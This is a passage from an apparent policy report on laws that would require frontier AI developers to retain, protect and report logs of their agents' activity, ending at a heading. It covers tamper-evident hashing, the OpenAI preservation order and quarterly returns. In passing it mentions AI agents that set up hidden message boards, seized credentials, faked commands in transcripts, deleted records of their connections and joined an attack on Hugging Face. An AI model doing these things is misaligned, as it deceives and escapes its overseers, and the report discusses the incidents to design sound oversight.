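The last period resembles the Illinois rule for audit reports, but it starts from last use, including internal use, instead of deployment. Illinois doesn't count internal use or outside testing as deployment, so a period of "deployment plus five years" might never have begun for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

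A US law that made developers keep every transcript could conflict with the Code of Practice. Signatories to the Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission, partly because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them. If the evaluator refuses permission, the developer and evaluator could agree in their test specification that the developer will hold an encrypted copy and the evaluator will hold the key. They would decrypt the copy only after a suspected incident or at the regulator's request.

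### Stop deletion after an incident

Ordinary retention periods should stop running once someone suspects a serious event:

> When any member of the developer's or a contractor's security or safety staff has reason to suspect a reportable incident, the developer shall, within one hour, suspend deletion of all records of the runs, models, credentials and systems involved. The suspension lasts until the regulator ends it in writing.

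Suspicion alone is enough to suspend deletion, because files might otherwise be deleted while staff debate whether an event meets the legal definition. False alarms do little harm, since Alder only has to keep some files for longer. The regulator should have to review each suspension every year, or files from minor scares will accumulate indefinitely.

The duty should extend beyond the normal logs, because responders often contain an intrusion by wiping and rebuilding a machine, which can destroy the attacker's files. OpenAI may have lost the earlier agent messages this way when it replaced its compromised software service. The clause should require staff to copy a machine's disk before rebuilding it and, where they safely can, its memory before switching it off. If containing the attack can't wait, they should record what they destroyed and why. They should also save the exact versions of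 the model and the monitor.

### What storage and review cost

A rough estimate shows that storage is affordable. Assume a large developer runs 30,000 agents at once, day and night, and that each writes 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token:

30,000 × 50 × 4 = 6 million bytes a second

That comes to about 0.5 terabytes a day, or 190 a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, two years of this text would cost about $7,600 a month to store. If each agent acts every 20 seconds and each event record takes 2 kilobytes, five years of event records would fill about 470 terabytes and cost another $9,500 a month.

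Tool results could be much larger than the agents' own text, since a one-line command may return an entire file. If they took up twenty times as much space, two years of them would fill 7,600 terabytes and cost about $152,000 a month to store. The total storage cost would be roughly $2 million a year, or 0.4% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the state laws' heavier duties. This estimate leaves out compression, which would lower the cost, and backup copies, which would raise it.

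Reviewing the logs would cost far more than storing them. The agents in this example write about 130 billion tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would read about 160,000 tokens, so Alder would need some 800,000 readers. Having an AI monitor read all the agents' output, at an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, would cost about $24 million a year, nearly twelve times as much as storage, even if the monitor skipped the tool results. Alder would probably run cheap searches of the structured fields first and send only suspicious runs to the monitor, which is another reason to specify those fields in the law.

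The archive is also sensitive because it would contain source code, research plans and some personal information. Storing more of it exposes more to theft. That risk is harder to quantify than the cost of disks, and it is the better reason to keep full text for two years instead of ten.

### Full capture, sampling and triggers

A developer could reduce all three costs by keeping less data, for example by saving only a random sample of runs. Sampling works well for measuring common behaviour but poorly for preserving evidence of rare events. If Anthropic had saved a random 1% of its test runs, and each of the three incidents it found in July had occurred in a single run, the chance of keeping at least one of them would have been about 3%.

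Sampling also makes it harder to trace communication between agents. When one agent messages another, a 1% sample will contain both transcripts only once in 10,000 times. A 1% sample of the July attack would have included about seven of the 700 agents involved. That might have been enough to show investigators that an attack took place, but almost certainly not how the agents organised it.

Event-triggered capture saves the full text only when a rule fires, for example when an agent contacts an unknown address. It uses little storage and can catch rare events, but only those that someone anticipated. A rule about outside connections would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up on an internal service. Triggered capture also tends to lose the events leading up to the trigger. A developer can reduce this loss by keeping everything for a short time and saving the recent past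 when a rule fires, as a dashboard camera does. But with a 30-day buffer, the records of the breaches that Anthropic found months later would have been deleted unless a rule had fired at the time.

Full capture loses the least evidence, though it misses actions outside the logged systems and costs the most to protect. At the storage prices assumed here, it is the sensible default for a large developer's own agents and for tests by its contractors. Sampling is more useful for choosing which stored runs people read closely. Triggers are more useful for deciding which runs they read first and which records they keep past the normal deletion date. A smaller frontier developer could reasonably keep event records for every run but save full text only for security tests, runs with outside network access and runs that a monitor flags. For the remaining runs, it would know what the agents did but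 often not why.

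## Protect logs against alteration and disclosure

The longer Alder keeps full logs, the more time people have to change or steal them. The manager who approved the faulty network policy might later want to change the record to show that they had seen the list of affected runs. An AI agent with administrator access could make a connection and delete the record of it a minute later. A logging law has to guard against alteration and theft, and settle who may read records that contain users' conversations, unreleased research and working attack methods.

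### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprints in Alder's records are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Two inputs could in principle share a hash, but nobody is known to have found such a pair for SHA-256, so a forger can't replace a true record with a false one that has the same hash.

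In a hash chain, each hash depends on all the records before it. Take records 55 to 58 of run 8841, where record 57 is the connection to the outside server, and write H for the hash function:

- C1 = H(record 55)
- C2 = H(C1, record 56)
- C3 = H(C2, record 57)
- C4 = H(C3, record 58)

If someone alters the address in record 57, C3 changes, and so does C4. An inspector who noted C4 beforehand can recompute the chain and see that something has changed.

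Checking a single record in a chain can take a lot of data, though. To verify record 57, the inspector needs C2, record 57 and every later record. In a log of a billion records, the inspector could have to collect nearly all of them. Even if Alder chained hashes of the records instead of the records, the inspector might need 32 gigabytes of hashes.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For the same four records, it looks like this:

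```
                  root = H(E, F)
                 /              \
        E = H(A, B)              F = H(C, D)
        /         \              /         \
  A = H(55)    B = H(56)    C = H(57)    D = H(58)
```

An inspector who has the root needs only two more hashes, D and E, to check record 57. She computes C from the record, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If her result matches the root she holds, record 57 was in the log with the same content when Alder computed that root. She doesn't need to see records 55, 56 or 58.

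Doubling the size of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so proving that one record belongs to a log of about a billion (2^30) records takes 30 hashes. With SHA-256, that is 960 bytes, less than half the assumed size of a single event record. Alder's 30,000 agents would write a billion event records in about eight days. The method already works at this scale, since public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites have used Merkle trees for more than a decade and hold billions of entries.

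Short records need extra protection. If a record can only read "approved" or "refused", anyone who has its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Alder should therefore add a random number to each record before hashing it. When the retention period ends, it can delete the record and the random number but keep the hash, so that inspectors can still verify the rest of the tree.

### Lodge the root outside the company

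If Alder keeps the tree to itself, someone who controls the log can change record 57, recompute C, F and the root, and show the inspector a consistent tree. Alder must therefore lodge each root with an organisation it doesn't control. It must do this at set times, because otherwise it could delay lodging a root until it had edited the awkward records.

The interval between roots determines how long someone has to tamper with a record unnoticed. If Alder lodged a root every midnight UTC, an attacker would have nearly 14 hours to alter the record of the 10:14 connection. With hourly roots, the attacker would have 46 minutes. A year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes, so storage is no reason to choose a longer interval. The regulator's system should raise an alert whenever a root fails to arrive, since a person or agent planning to alter a record might first stop Alder from lodging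 roots.

Alder could also publish its roots without revealing anything about the underlying records. This would protect the company if the regulator lost its copy or someone falsely accused Alder of tampering.

A matching root shows that a record has not changed since Alder lodged the root, but not that the record was true when Alder's systems wrote it. If an agent fakes a command in its transcript, as some of OpenAI's did in July, a Merkle tree preserves the false command. A matching root also does not show that Alder recorded every event. If the network gateway's logging had been off at 02:14, the tree for that hour would omit the connection and still be valid.

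### Separate control and a second source

Hashes also can't stop someone from destroying a record, or bring the original back. Alder needs to make alteration difficult, partly by separating control of the logs from control of the agents. The tool server that an agent uses should be able to add records but not change or delete them, and any early deletion should require two people from different teams. Alder also has to keep the log administrators' passwords apart from its other secrets. Otherwise, an agent that obtained access tokens for the secrets store, as OpenAI's agents did, might gain control of the logs too.

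Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. Some cloud services offer a mode in which even the customer's most senior administrator can't make that date earlier. But this also preserves mistakes, including personal data that Alder should never have collected. Alder can reduce this problem by encrypting each run's text with a separate key. When it has to delete the text, it destroys the key, which makes the remaining file unreadable.

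An inspector needs another source to find events that are missing from the log. Alder's cloud provider can record the addresses, time and size of each connection without seeing its content. The inspector could pick 100 connections at random from the provider's records and look for each one in Alder's log. This check would have about a 99.4% chance of revealing a gap if the log lacked 5% of all connections, but only about a 1% chance if it lacked one in 10,000. A program that compares the two sets of records in full would catch both gaps, and Alder could run it every day. Neither check would cover messages that stay on an internal service.

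### Two ways to comply with rule 17a-4

A statute that named each of these techniques would soon be out of date. SHA-1 was once a standard hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. US securities rule 17a-4 is a more durable model. It governs the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and themselves.

The SEC's recordkeeping rule for broker-dealers once accepted electronic records only in write-once storage, according to the staff guide *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). Amendments adopted in October 2022 kept that option and added an alternative. A firm may now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, identifies any individual responsible, and can recreate the original record. The SEC expected that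 many firms could do this with systems they already used for business.

The rule also requires either an executive officer or an outside party to sign an undertaking to provide the records. The firm must supply them in a reasonably usable electronic format, along with the audit trail. A cloud provider that stores the records must undertake not to impede an examination. The SEC allows a lighter undertaking for cloud providers, but not if the firm needs the provider's help to decrypt its own records.

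Some in the industry doubted that the alternative was technology-neutral. Melissa MacGregor objected that the proposed audit trail still dictated specific technology and formats and would make it harder for firms to adopt later innovations, according to a brief from Smarsh, which sells archiving software. Anthony Diana, a lawyer at Reed Smith, expected that firms would need time to test whether their systems qualified. Any rule specific enough to enforce will attract some of this criticism, but giving firms two ways to comply is still better than giving them one.

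The audit-trail route has a weakness that matters more for AI developers. It works only if whoever alters a record cannot also alter the trail. A clerk at a brokerage would rarely have the access to do both, but an agent with administrator control might. A frontier law could borrow the rule's two options and add outside lodging:

> A developer shall keep each required record in a system that either prevents any person or program from altering or deleting it during the retention period, or records every alteration and deletion, with its time and author, and can restore the original. No person or program that operates the developer's agents shall administer that system. Every hour, the developer shall file with the regulator a value that would reveal any later change to the records.

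The regulator could then list acceptable hash functions in guidance and replace them as they weaken.

### Who should hold the sensitive records

None of these measures keeps a log secret, and who a leak harms depends on what the log contains. A leaked conversation harms the user, and leaked training methods harm Alder. A transcript from a security test may contain a working attack on software that thousands of other companies run, and a transcript from a biology test may contain instructions that would help someone make a weapon.

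| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission to the regulator | Officials can search with their own tools, without revealing what they are looking for | One break-in exposes every developer | Hourly roots, reports, and event records around an incident |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | The text never leaves the building | The developer controls the room and the computers | Full transcripts and dangerous technical content |
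| Custody by a third party | A copy survives if the developer loses or deletes its own | The custodian becomes another target for thieves | Encrypted copies of event records |

An office that held full transcripts from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and state emergency agencies are not set up to guard such an archive. This is a good reason to inspect the most sensitive material on site. The Illinois General Assembly already allows a developer to require auditors to work on its premises and to restrict their notes and copies.

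The copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023 shows what can go wrong with on-site inspection. OpenAI had the publishers examine its training data on laptops it supplied, in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times, describe the arrangement in a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress, and that its engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for the change that caused the loss, and that the plaintiffs only had to rerun their searches.

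The two sides also dispute what OpenAI could search. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its training data and output logs for their articles, although it had already done so. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). A regulator could avoid much of this kind of dispute by searching the logs with its own software, on a machine that the developer's staff can't change. The law should also require a senior officer to state under oath which tools the company has for searching its logs.

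Custody works best when the decryption key is divided. Alder could split the key to its encrypted copy among itself, the custodian and the regulator, so that any two could open a file but none could alone. If Alder deleted its own records, the regulator and the custodian could still read the copy. A second copy would double the modest cost of storing the event records, and the custodian would charge a fee. Alder would probably choose and pay the custodian, so the regulator should have to approve the choice.

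### The preservation order against OpenAI

Users' conversations are difficult to regulate because developers promise to delete them. According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), OpenAI schedules deleted ChatGPT conversations for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them.

The news publishers wanted such conversations as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve those conversations without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May then directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from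 that day on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the versions for large companies and universities. It also covered businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the plaintiffs' demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments.

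Wang denied OpenAI's motion for reconsideration on 16 May, and District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Stein reasoned that one could infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

The duty ended by agreement after about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from it as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the plaintiffs had named, wherever the users were.

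Privacy law is the most likely reason for the European exception, which the stipulation does not explain. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a legal obligation justifies keeping personal data only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A US logging statute would not meet that test, so Alder would need another legal ground for keeping a European user's conversations.

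The parties also dispute whether OpenAI complied with the order. OpenAI and the plaintiffs had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, and the News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of them because it kept deleting logs while the order was in force. Moreno reports that OpenAI denies violating the order. If OpenAI had filed hashes of the preserved logs with the court each day, the court could have checked later whether any were missing or altered.

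Once OpenAI had kept the logs, the plaintiffs could ask to read them. The plaintiffs say they first sought a sample of 120 million conversations, while OpenAI says they had earlier demanded 1.4 billion. In January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's ruling that OpenAI must hand over 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that had satisfied Wang: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the plaintiffs could use the material. Both judges rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and produce only what it found, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output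 logs. OpenAI notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate case.

A logging law that covered users' conversations would therefore create an archive that people suing a developer could demand to see. Legislators could bar civil litigants from obtaining records that a company keeps only because the law requires it, but this would also deny evidence to people the model had injured.

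Alder would do better to store less. For ordinary customers, it could keep event records that show the time, the model version and what the safeguards did, with a code in place of the user's name. It would save the conversation text only when a monitor flagged serious misuse or staff suspected a reportable incident. Alder would lose some evidence of misuse that no monitor caught, but that seems acceptable because most private conversations would stay out of the archive. It would still log the full text of its own agents' work, which involves far fewer promises to the public.

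Alder should tell users about these exceptions before they start a conversation. Suspending deletion of users' conversations also needs closer supervision than suspending deletion of agents' transcripts. The regulator might have to renew the suspension every 60 days instead of every year, and limit it to the relevant accounts or dates.

### Redactions and public records

Developers usually make the first decision about what the public can see. In Illinois, they may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the type of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

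State officials may see no more of an audit than the public does. The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to publish a redacted copy of its audit report and send the same version to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. However, the audit section doesn't require the developer to supply an unredacted copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials would also receive the redacted report, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

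Letting a developer decide what to redact is risky even when it has a legitimate reason to hide something. Before handing over the 20 million conversations, OpenAI ran an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang said at a hearing that the data was "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version a week later, according to the News Plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could complain to a judge, but a member of the public reading a redacted audit report has no similar remedy under the Illinois redaction clause. The regulator should therefore receive the full text and have the power to overrule redactions.

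The state laws also exempt many documents from freedom-of-information requests. Illinois exempts incident reports, reports on the risks of internal use, auditors' working papers and reports from employees who raise concerns. California also exempts incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and will start publishing anonymised summaries of them in 2027. In 2029, Illinois will start publishing anonymised, aggregated information on incidents.

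These exemptions make it hard for the public to judge whether a company is complying. In 2029, an Illinois resident could read Alder's framework, its redacted audit report and a state summary listing, for example, four critical safety incidents reported by developers. She couldn't tell whether any of the four was Alder's, whether Alder had reported it on time, or whether a redacted page in the audit described it. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also make the summaries vaguer so that readers can't guess which company was involved.

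Some secrecy is necessary. Publishing a security weakness before Alder has fixed it would help attackers, and employees may not come forward if their employer can read their reports. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't request their incident reports. But these reasons don't justify hiding whether a report arrived within 72 hours or whether an auditor found the company substantially compliant, so a regulator could publish both under the company's name. It could also release an incident report after, say, two years, unless the developer showed that a specific passage would still cause harm.

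Until the full report is public, auditors could state publicly whether the redactions hide anything important to their conclusions, as METR did after OpenAI redacted its report. On the day it publishes the redacted version, the developer could also publish a hash of the full report combined with a random number, and give the number to the regulator. When the full text became public, the regulator would release the number so that anyone could check whether the redacted passages had been changed.

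## Schedule the periodic reports

The hashes that Alder lodges every hour can reveal changes to its logs, but they don't show what its agents did. A regulator who hasn't opened the logs depends on reports to learn that. The law can tie a report to the calendar, to an event such as a model's release, or to a yearly review of the company's own rules.

Reports due on fixed dates are best for things that change gradually or out of public view, such as how widely a company uses agents internally. The regulator knows when each report is due and can notice if it is missing. A release report gives users and officials details about a model just as people start using it, but a developer never has to write one for a model it does not release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Yearly reviews make sense for frontier AI frameworks because staff have to follow a procedure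 for some time before anyone can tell whether it works.

### The current cycles

| Regime | On fixed dates | When a model appears or changes | Rules and registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Public transparency report by the time of release | Yearly framework review; 30 days to publish a material change |
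| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but the state must agree to another schedule | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, with less certainty about who approves another schedule | As in California, but large developers' risk summaries must be machine-readable | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every year |
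| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Risk assessment and public report | Yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Updated model report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models | Notice within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold; model report by the time the model goes on the market | Framework assessment at least every 12 months |

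The quarterly duty in the state laws covers a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the Illinois text and the Assembly version of New York's amendments, published by the New York State Senate, don't require a new assessment each quarter or list what a summary must contain. If Alder assessed its internal use in January and not again until December, it could argue that it had nothing to send in between, even if it had doubled the number of agents. Alder's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, but Alder decides how often to do so.

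Developers also have some control over when a release report is due. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the framework has to explain how the developer decides what counts as substantial. Alder could make twenty small updates, each below its own threshold for a substantial change, without publishing anything new. A developer may also publish the report at the same time as the model, which informs users in time but gives officials no chance to ask about the report before release.

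For each release, a developer can include the required information in a system card instead of writing a separate document, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

The Code of Practice goes further than the state laws by requiring signatories to update reports on models already on the market. Signatories can skip a six-monthly update in some cases, such as when the model hasn't changed.

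New York's and Illinois's disclosure statements identify the company, its offices and its main owners. They are due early if ownership of a model or the information in the statement changes materially. They cover training or safeguards only if the state asks for it. In New York, large developers must also pay a share of the regulator's running costs. MultiState says California's law has no such requirement.

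### "Another reasonable schedule"

Under SB 53, a large developer can replace the three-month cycle with another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The office doesn't have to approve it. In New York, the developer can only request a different schedule, and the three-month cycle applies unless the Department of Financial Services agrees. Davis Polk reads the New York Act the same way.

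The Illinois General Assembly lets the developer specify the schedule and communicate it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The phrase "agreed upon by the Agency" could mean that the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reads it as covering the schedule. The legislature probably intended that reading, since it added the phrase to a clause that otherwise follows California's.

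Some flexibility is useful. If Alder finishes its risk assessments in February, May, August and November, summaries due a month later would contain fresher information than summaries tied to the calendar quarter. But none of the laws defines "reasonable". A developer in California could propose one summary a year, and the state would have to argue about the meaning of the word before it could call the next summary late. A drafter can keep the useful part by letting developers choose their dates but not a longer interval:

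> A developer may choose other due dates by notifying the regulator in writing, but consecutive reports may be no more than 100 days apart.

Little is publicly known about how California's option has worked in 2026. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the schedules developers chose and the number of summaries they filed don't appear to be public. The state's yearly reports on incidents start in 2027, but the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 doesn't mention that they will include a count of internal-use summaries. The public can see release documents, such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, but can't tell whether OpenAI or any other developer sent California a summary on time.

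New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The state could add each company's reporting schedule and the date of its last summary without revealing the summary's contents.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The federal government came close to a quarterly reporting system before any of the state laws existed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

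The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have covered computing clusters with very fast connections between machines and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds.

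Reporting would have worked in two steps. On 15 January, April, July and October, each company would email the bureau a notice of the covered activities it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and it would have seven days to answer any follow-up question. The questions had to cover:

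- training activities under way or planned, and how the company protected them from attack
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected those
- results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and any safety measures taken in response
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks

The bureau planned to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. It therefore justified its questions mainly by the military's need for available, reliable and secure models. But the questions about tests also covered biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication.

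The look-ahead is the best part of the design, because officials would often hear about a model before its training began. But it covers only plans that exist on the due date. Suppose a company decided on 16 April to start a 64-day run on 20 April. The run would end on 23 June, three weeks before the July notice. According to the proposal's introduction, companies would report on the past quarter as well as the next six months. But the clause on the notice covers only planned activities, so a company could have argued that a finished run didn't belong in it.

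The thresholds had gaps too. The rule counted operations per training run, while the state laws count them per model. Neither of Alder's two training stages passed 10^26 operations on its own, and its 50,000 chips were too few to qualify as a covered cluster, so Alder might not have had to give notice.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never put the rule into effect. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* refers to the order as "now-repealed". A reporting system based on an executive order can end this quickly, which is a good reason to put the schedule in a statute.

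### A one-page quarterly return

For returns to be useful, every developer must fill in the same fields. Alder's return for the first quarter of 2027, due on 15 April, might read as follows.

| Field | Alder's entry, 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Models in training | Alder-5: began 1 March; 5.4 × 10^25 operations so far; 3 × 10^26 planned |
| Models in internal use | Alder-4 (1.1 × 10^26 operations): up to 30,000 agents at once. One smaller model (6 × 10^25): up to 4,000 |
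| Plans for the next six months | Alder-5 to enter internal use in September; no release planned |
| Evaluations | 14 completed, 3 of them by outside evaluators; 1 stopped early; none changed a risk rating |
| Safeguards changed | 22 changes; 3 loosened a safeguard; 1 exceeded its approved scope and time (C-1904) |
| Agents outside their permissions | 3 runs, including run 8841 on 9 March |
| Monitoring | 96% of runs covered; 38 of 40 staged cases caught; longest wait for a person to open an alert, 4 hours 51 minutes |
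| Incidents | Open on 1 January: 1. Opened: 2. Closed: 1. Open on 31 March: 2 |
| Logging gaps | One network gateway recorded nothing for 2 hours 40 minutes on 19 February; Alder lodged all 2,160 hourly roots |
| Corrections to the last return | None |
| Signature | A named senior officer, with the date and the names of the staff who supplied each figure |

The regulator can check some of this without visiting Alder. The number of incidents still open on 31 March must match the number open at the start of the next return, and Alder-5's compute total can't fall. If Alder reports 22 safeguard changes, an auditor should find 22 entries in the change log. The look-ahead comes from the Commerce proposal. The row on training covers unfinished models that no release report would mention.

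The form has to define its units. If Alder counts a suite of 100 tests as one evaluation and another developer counts it as 100, the second company will look far more diligent. The form should also define "loosened" to include any change that lets an agent do something it couldn't do before, even if the company calls the change an exception or a test setting. The return should cover contractors' work too.

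Officials should use the incident counts to decide what to ask next. Alder's entry for C-1904, for instance, should prompt a request for the full change record. Some developers will object that counts reward the wrong behaviour, since a company that opens more incidents may simply be looking harder, and they will be right if officials rank companies by the totals.

### Why a nil return needs a signature

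If Birch, the developer with no sales, files nothing in April, the regulator can't tell without asking whether Birch had a quiet quarter, forgot the deadline or decided to hide something. If the law requires a summary only when an assessment exists, the regulator might not ask.

A signed nil return avoids this. An officer who has to write "no safeguards loosened" will usually ask the people who would know, and will have to explain the answer later if it was wrong. New York and Illinois both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A missing summary is hard to treat as a false statement, but a government lawyer can compare a signed "none" with the logs. An officer who signed without asking anyone would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

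Under the Commerce proposal's version of this rule, a company that had reported a covered activity and had nothing new to report would have had to affirm that for seven consecutive quarters (21 months) before it could stop. In a logging law, the duty should last as long as the developer is training a frontier model or using one internally, because a 21-month period might end while the model was still in use.

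Developers should state separately for each field that they have nothing to report, because a single "nothing to report" box for the whole form would be too easy to tick. They should always fill in the fields on monitoring and logging gaps, because the regulator needs that information to assess a report of no incidents.

### How often to report

If quarterly returns are due 15 days after the quarter ends, the regulator learns of an event on 1 January on 15 April, 104 days later, and of an event on 31 March after 15 days. The average delay is about two months, long enough for a developer to have replaced the model the return describes. Monthly returns with the same 15 days for preparation would cut the average to about a month.

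In the OpenAI case, an internal team noticed the agents' message board around 26 May. A quarterly report for April to June, due on 15 July, would have disclosed this two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, whereas a monthly report for May, due on 15 June, would have done so 26 days before the attack began. The earlier report would have helped only if the team had passed on what it saw and an official had recognised its significance, which OpenAI's own incident managers missed. Requiring developers to list every run in which an agent broke its permissions would have improved the odds somewhat.

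Developers could afford monthly returns. The bureau estimated that its quarterly system would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter. If a monthly return took as long as a quarterly one, each company would spend 1,000 hours a year, or $200,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. That is 0.04% of the $500 million revenue threshold. The first return might take longer, and later ones might take less time once software could fill in the counts from the logs.

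Continuous reporting would remove the delay, but an agency might not be able to read everything it received. Alder's agents produce about 130 million event records a day. If software at the agency flagged one record in 100,000 and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, reviewing Alder's records alone would take about 40 full-time analysts. An agency that received a warning and left it unread would also share the blame for what followed, and developers could say they had told the government everything.

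Quarterly returns are frequent enough for most of the fields if the law also requires short notices of the few changes that can't wait. A developer could have five working days to tell the regulator that a frontier model had entered internal use for the first time, that training had passed the compute threshold, or that a loosened safeguard had stayed loose for more than a week. The EU's two-week notice on compute is a precedent for the compute notice. Ten developers would send 40 one-page returns a year plus some notices, which a small office could read properly. The law should let the office switch to monthly returns if it finds that notices often come too late. Serious incidents need much shorter deadlines.

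### One form for several regulators

From 2027 a large developer will have to send internal-use summaries to three states. The laws are similar enough for one document to satisfy all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template", and Morrison Foerster thinks New York's amendments may help large developers comply in several states. A single release report already serves all three states, because the developer publishes it once on its website. Developers could also use one form for their disclosure statements if they renewed it every year, as Illinois requires.

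However, no state has to accept another state's form, because the laws provide only for federal equivalents. New York's office may designate a federal rule whose incident reporting requirements are at least as strict as its own. A developer following that rule would still have to send New York a copy of each incident report and submit the quarterly summaries separately. Illinois would go further and treat a developer as complying with the whole Act to the extent that it met the federal standard, but only if that standard also required independent audits. Neither provision has much effect yet because no federal frontier law is in force.

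The states' rules on sharing between agencies also differ. The New York text lets the office pass internal-use summaries to other governmental entities. The Illinois clause on sharing covers only incident reports, and names the state's own institutions and the federal government but not other states. California might therefore never receive Alder's summary if it relied on Illinois to forward it.

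It would be simpler for the developer to send the same file to every regulator on the same day:

> A developer that files a return in the common form with another state or the federal government satisfies this section if it sends this regulator an identical copy on the same day. The regulator may require an annex for information that the common form omits.

Each state would then hold its own copy and could enforce its own law if the contents were false. Without the annex, states would have to agree on every new field, and the form might never improve. Europe would probably need a longer annex, since the Code of Practice calls for much more detail on each model than a one-page return contains.

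The common form should include both a readable page and a data file with fixed field names and units. Illinois requires machine-readable risk summaries in large developers' release reports to help people verify claims about models. But the Act doesn't prescribe a format or field names, so two developers could both comply with files that no program could compare. The requirement also doesn't cover the quarterly summaries. If the three state agencies published one template before the first returns in 2027, they could compare every developer's figures from the start.

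## Define reportable incidents and set the deadlines

A quarterly return comes too late if an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems or a thief has copied a model's weights. For such events a law needs a separate rule with four parts: the event, the harm it must cause, the moment the clock starts and the time allowed. In one part of California's rule, the event is loss of control of a frontier model, the harm is death or bodily injury, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the time allowed is 15 days. The first three parts often have more effect than the number of days on what a regulator hears and when, though legislators argue most about the number of days.

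### The definitions, word by word

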